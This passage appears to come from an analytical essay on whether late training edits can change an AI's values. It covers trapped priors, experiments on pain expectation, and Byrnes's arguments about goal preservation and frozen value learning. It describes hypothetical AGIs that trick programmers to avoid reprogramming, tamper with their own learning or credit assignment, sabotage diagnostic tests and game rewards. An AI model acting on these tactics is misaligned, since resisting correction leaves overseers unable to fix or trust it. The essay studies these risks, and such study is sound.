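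These results look more like a change of style than a consolidation of values. Amaral and Aschheim propose suitable tests of consolidation, such as measuring how much training it takes to reverse a preference and checking whether the preference survives training on other tasks, but they did not run them. Their experiment shows that late training can change a finished model's style within a few steps, which is evidence of malleability.

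### Telling a thin layer from a changed value

A model's behavior could change and revert quickly because late training affects a thin layer over something stable. Post-training might select a helpful persona, training on insecure code might select a malicious one, and training on 120 good examples might bring back the helpful one, all without changing what any of the personas values. Aydin and colleagues describe late alignment as a coating in a similar sense. This explanation fits the loss of refusals after chemistry training, but it fits the stability of Tice and colleagues' models through 728 million tokens less well.

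On either reading, none of these experiments found a value that late training could not change. They give more reason to worry that a late edit will be superficial than that it will have no effect. A brain-like AGI would have some protection against superficial edits, because it would keep learning from the new reward rule instead of being trained once, briefly.

An experiment could test whether late training replaces a value or only masks it by measuring how easily the old value comes back. Researchers would train one model to put truthfulness before care, as in the dilemma about the drug trial, then use late training to make it put care first. They would train a control model to put care first from the beginning. Once the two models made the same choices, the researchers would train both on unrelated material and check whether their choices drifted. They would then train both to put truthfulness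 first and count the examples each needed. If the control needed 1,000 and the edited model only 50, the old value had probably survived the late training. If both needed about 1,000, the late training had probably replaced it.

The control model would have to be trained on just as much text about truthful assistants, presented as other characters. Otherwise the edited model might relearn faster only because it had learned more about truthfulness. The researchers should also use equal amounts of early and late data, restore the learning rate before the late stage, and repeat the experiment with the two values swapped. An early value that survived these conditions would be much better evidence of lock-in than the present results.

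*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a related, direct test of the persona explanation. During harmful fine-tuning, an additional objective would keep the model's portrayals of other personas unchanged. If the assistant still became malicious, the fine-tuning would probably have changed which persona the assistant resembles without damaging the model's ability to tell personas apart.

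Small models are better suited than the most capable ones to testing whether late training changes a model's values, because the most capable models might behave as if their values had changed in order to keep the old ones.

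## Other ways a late edit can fail

Even if only certain animals had critical periods, a late reward edit could still fail. The tidy robot might never encounter the new reward. It might act to keep its old values, or its designers might have switched off the learning that would change them. None of these failures requires anything like the closing of a critical period, so rejecting the comparison with goslings does not show that late edits work.

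### An act the agent never tries

Suppose the robot learned in its first year that taking the jigsaw out of its box makes the room untidy, and it now values this act at −5. The family wants the jigsaw ready when the daughter comes home from school, so the programmers edit the code to give a reward of 10 for laying it out. The robot still values taking it out at −5 and doing nothing at 0, so it prefers to do nothing.

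If the robot learns only from its own experience, it has to lay out the jigsaw to discover the new reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 10.

| Tries under the new rule | Value of laying out the jigsaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −2.15 |
| 3 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 0.16 |

After four tries, the robot prefers laying out the jigsaw to doing nothing. If it tries a disliked act once in every 200 choices, four tries take about 800 choices. If it never tries laying out the jigsaw, the value it assigns to doing so stays at −5.

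Raising the learning rate would help less than making the robot lay out the jigsaw more often. At a rate of 1, a single try would correct the value completely, but the robot would still take about 200 steps to make that try. If the programmers left the rate at 0.1 and made the robot lay out the jigsaw on every tenth step, it would change its preference after about 40 steps.

A robot that overestimates the reward from an act tends to correct the mistake, because it performs the act and gets less than it expected, at least until another act looks better. If it underestimates the reward, it avoids the act and doesn't find out that it was wrong. Late edits that reward something the agent dislikes are therefore more likely to fail unnoticed than edits that penalise something it likes. The imprinted chicks that fled from new objects were in much the same position as a robot that avoids an act,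 and forced exposure was enough to get them attached to those objects too.

Programmers could force exposure on a machine too, or train it on records of another robot laying out jigsaws. But they would first have to notice the problem. An act that never happens is easier to overlook than a wrong act, which leaves evidence. This is particularly true for an AGI, which has an enormous range of possible acts.

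### When an expectation supplies its own evidence

Sometimes even repeated experience isn't enough. A person with a strong fear of spiders can meet many harmless spiders and remain afraid. This is another of Alexander's trapped priors, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers a mechanism for trapped priors that involve bodily reactions. Byrnes proposes that the brain has learned predictors of reactions such as a racing heart, and that these predictors can also trigger the reactions. Unless the brainstem has direct evidence to the contrary, the prediction determines the reaction. A prediction of alarm therefore makes the person alarmed, which confirms the prediction.

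The predictor then has no error to learn from. In Byrnes's imprinting circuit, the Steering Subsystem sends an error signal of zero once the window has passed. In a trapped prior, the error is zero because the circuit compares the predictor with its own output. Since alarm is unpleasant, it also works as a negative reward, so the person learns to dislike spiders that have never hurt anyone. Byrnes thinks such a reaction may persist through thousands of repetitions and may take carefully designed exposure therapy to change.

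The loop need not be complete to cause trouble. Suppose that what a learner experiences is a mixture of its expectation V and the actual outcome r:

experience = wV + (1 − w)r

Here w is the weight of the expectation, between 0 and 1. If the learner updates its value towards this experience, the usual rule becomes

V ← V + α(1 − w)(r − V)

The expectation has the same effect as a lower learning rate. With α = 0.1 and w = 0.9, the robot would have to lay out the jigsaw 41 times instead of four before it preferred doing so. It would eventually learn unless w = 1.

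Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) make the same point about people in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*. They consider it implausible that expectation alone determines what someone feels, so this mechanism by itself should only slow learning. They add a second mechanism, in which people learn less from experiences that contradict their expectations. In the formula, α is lower for those experiences.

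Their experiment tested how long a baseless expectation can last. The 111 participants felt heat on the forearm, watched videos of other people in pain, or mentally rotated objects. Before each trial they saw ten dots, which supposedly showed how ten earlier participants had rated the same stimulus. The researchers had generated the dots at random around a high or low average. People who saw high dots expected more pain or effort and then reported more, whatever the real intensity. Over three days and up to 72 trials, the effect on their reports shrank only modestly. They also adjusted their expectations more after experiences that agreed with the dots.

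Some participants may have reported what they thought other people had felt. The dots also looked like new information on every trial, which gave people some reason to keep trusting them. An earlier experiment by Jepma and colleagues partly avoids these problems. As *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes it, people first learned to associate geometric shapes with drawings of thermometers at high or low temperatures. They then received the same heat after every shape, but their expectations still affected how much pain they reported, in a self-reinforcing cycle. According to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, the shapes also affected involuntary bodily responses and pain-related brain activity, so the participants were not merely being agreeable.

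Neither experiment measured what people want. Whether an AGI could have trapped priors depends on how its designers write the reward code. The tidy robot's code calculates reward from a camera image and doesn't use the robot's expectations, so w is 0. The risk is greater in designs where learned predictors feed into the reward, as Thought Assessors do in Byrnes's model of the brain. Programmers could then edit the written part of the reward while a learned part kept confirming its own predictions.

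### Agents that prefer to keep their values

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, in which an agent avoids certain situations because it foresees that they would change its desires in a way it doesn't want.

From outside, such an agent could look like the robot that never lays out the jigsaw. But that robot stays away because it expects a bad result, whereas the deliberate avoider may stay away because it expects a large reward. The deliberate avoider has to understand how its own training works and plan around it, which the small agents in the LoCA experiments could not do. It also has to be plastic, just as only a person who could become addicted needs to avoid cigarettes to prevent addiction.

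An AGI may try to keep its desires because it judges any change to them by the values it has now. Byrnes gives an example in *The technical alignment problem*. An AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open her laptop and considers letting her reprogram it. It predicts that it would then stop working on cancer and that a cure would become less likely, so by its current values this plan scores worse than tricking her. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the future. This is a case of *instrumental convergence*, in which agents with very different aims have reason to use some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining money and preventing changes to their goals.

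People reason this way too. Byrnes imagines a man who has campaigned for nuclear disarmament for years. Somebody offers him a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed, and the drug would make him stop caring about it.

How well avoidance protects a value depends on the edit. If the programmers reward the tidy robot for laying out the jigsaw, it can protect its old values by never laying it out, without giving up anything it wants. If they penalise packing the jigsaw away, it can avoid the penalties only by leaving the jigsaw on the carpet. It would then behave as the family wished while still wanting a clear carpet, and might go back to packing the jigsaw away once nobody was enforcing the rule.

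An AGI might also protect its desires more directly, by breaking into its own code to lower its learning rate or by building a successor with the same desires and different rules for updating them. Byrnes also suggests that it could give itself a button for inspecting each change to its desires before the change took effect.

Even an AGI that couldn't change its own code might be able to interfere with *credit assignment*, the part of learning that links a reward to its apparent cause. In Byrnes's example, someone gets punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa afterwards. An agent that understood this process might misdirect it on purpose. If the programmers made the robot lay out the jigsaw, it could perhaps concentrate on the bare table nearby when the reward arrived, and come to like bare tables even more. Byrnes thinks this general kind of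 manipulation is probably possible, but nobody knows how precisely an AGI could do it.

Byrnes nevertheless calls goal preservation a very strong default but not a certainty. The argument applies mainly to desires about the distant future, and an agent can have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change. Adults often look back on decades of changing desires and say that they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could call this a rationalisation of changes they could not prevent. An AGI might also want to protect its desires but be unable to.

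People may tolerate such changes because they don't plan very hard. A much more capable agent would plan harder and might resist them. That seems a fair worry if the agent's other desires are weak or easy to get around. It doesn't apply to an agent that wants its programmers to remain able to correct it, because resisting a correction would work against its own goals. Alignment researchers call such an agent *corrigible*. Designers can't escape the problem by building an AGI with no preferences about the future, because Byrnes expects that it would accomplish little and lose out to competitors that had them.

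Researchers have already found that current language models sometimes act to preserve their values during training.

This cause of lock-in should become more serious as agents become more capable. *The technical alignment problem* explains that early in training, an AGI is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its goals, even if those goals are bad. Later it may be able to interfere, and its designers then have to hope it has become corrigible. Byrnes calls this transition a "terrifying handoff". He doesn't think designers can realistically make interference impossible for a highly intelligent and motivated AGI.

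Edits might also stop working without much warning. Engineers usually fix a misbehaving agent by turning it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. This works until the agent can plan around the engineers, who may then be unable to tell whether an edit worked or the agent is deceiving them. A long record of successful edits to weaker agents would then be weak evidence that edits will work on the next agent.

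### Designers who stop the learning

An AGI's designers may have their own reason to keep its values from changing, because learning brings the value function closer to the reward code, including its mistakes. The tidy robot may eventually discover that it can earn full reward by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the ceiling camera, and with more learning it will come to want to do that. Researchers call this *specification gaming*. Byrnes mentions a Tetris program that learned to survive forever by pausing the game. An AGI rewarded for good feedback from people might kidnap their families to get it.

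A designer who likes the robot as it is before it discovers the photograph could stop its value function from learning further. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* presents this as a dilemma, because stopping the updates also causes problems.

A late edit can also fail because the final values depend on the course of training. The robot will keep whatever values it has when its designers stop the updates, and those may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random numbers it started with. Byrnes considers this the lesser problem. Still, if the robot kept learning, people could at least read the reward code and try to work out what would score highest under it.

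He worries more about new situations. Suppose a guest falls asleep on the sofa for the first time. A robot that was still learning would get a score from the code that evening. A frozen one has only its old idea of tidiness, formed in a house without overnight guests, and might treat the guest as clutter and try to move him. With an AGI the consequences could be much worse. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything has a mind, and no longer values people's lives above those of rocks.

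Byrnes suspects that people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" largely mean "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so their answer seems sensible to them. An AGI without those reactions would have only the associations it had learned for the word. A commenter on the essay replies that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes attributes the good behaviour of today's language models mainly to their having learned by imitating people, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to do. He also notes in a footnote that even strange science-fiction cases are familiar to a language model, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. Tests may not settle how a model would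 handle truly new cases, since any case people can think of may resemble something they have already written about.

Stopping all value learning at the right moment would work best if the agent learned the intended value first and the exploits later. Byrnes doubts that this is the usual order. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it misleading them. If he is right, stopping early would preserve the wrong value.

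He has more hope for freezing values selectively. One version is his plan to set a desire by hand and then prevent any other from rivalling it. Another would allow certain updates only when the evidence was good, much as he thinks learning updates human compassion only when other people are actually present.

Byrnes illustrates the second version with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. He would refuse. An AGI rewarded only for what people can observe would tend to learn that it can gain by misbehaving in secret. Byrnes thinks part of the difference is that the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him, and getting away with harming absent victims doesn't retrain this reaction.

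Either kind of freezing can defeat a late edit. If the whole value function has a learning rate of zero, the rewards calculated by the new code won't change it. If the designers have capped every other desire below the robot's desire for tidiness, a new rule about other people's belongings may teach the robot some respect for the jigsaw, but never enough to outweigh its desire for a clear carpet. The programmers could lift the cap if they knew about it, but after ten years and a change of staff, they might not know.

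### Comparison with imprinting

| | Cause | When it begins | What could reverse it | Does it grow with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | Early experience supplies the object of an inborn drive, and the bird then avoids other objects | Usually within days of hatching | Several days with a new object, though the old preference may return | No clear reason to expect it |
| Missing experience | The agent avoids an act it undervalues, or its expectation distorts the result | At any age | Enough tries, with a reward signal that doesn't depend on the expectation | Unclear: better planning could reduce the need for tries but also make avoidance more effective |
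| The agent's own preferences | The agent foresees that an edit would frustrate its goals | Once it understands its training and can influence it | An older copy, or retraining that the agent can't obstruct | Yes, by default |
| Designers' choice | Designers stop or limit value updates | Whenever they choose | Switching the updates back on | Perhaps, because a more capable agent finds more flaws in the reward code |

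Imprinting is most like missing experience, since in both cases the learner stays away from what would teach it. It is much less like goal preservation, because a gosling that flees from a strange goose is afraid of the goose, and presumably doesn't know that staying near her might change whom it wants to follow.

These causes can reinforce one another. An AGI whose designers froze its values would have reason to oppose unfreezing them if it had goals about the future. The freeze would then be hard to reverse in practice, even though changing the code would be easy. Similarly, an AGI that had avoided an act only because it undervalued the act might later work out that trying it would change its desires, and start avoiding it to prevent that change.

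An agent that protects its values would also be harder to diagnose. Programmers who suspect that the robot lacks experience can make it lay out the jigsaw four times and check whether the value rises. If it does, they have found the cause and begun to repair it. But an agent protecting its values might sabotage the test, and a copy of that agent would have the same reason to. The programmers would do better to restore a copy saved before the agent could interfere, if they had one and still controlled the machine.

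Whether an edit comes too late to avoid this kind of failure depends on what the agent can understand and do, not directly on its age or how long it has trained. A simple household robot might never reach the point where an edit is too late, even after many years. A very capable AGI might reach it early in training, while its value function was still changing quickly and its designers still expected to make many corrections.
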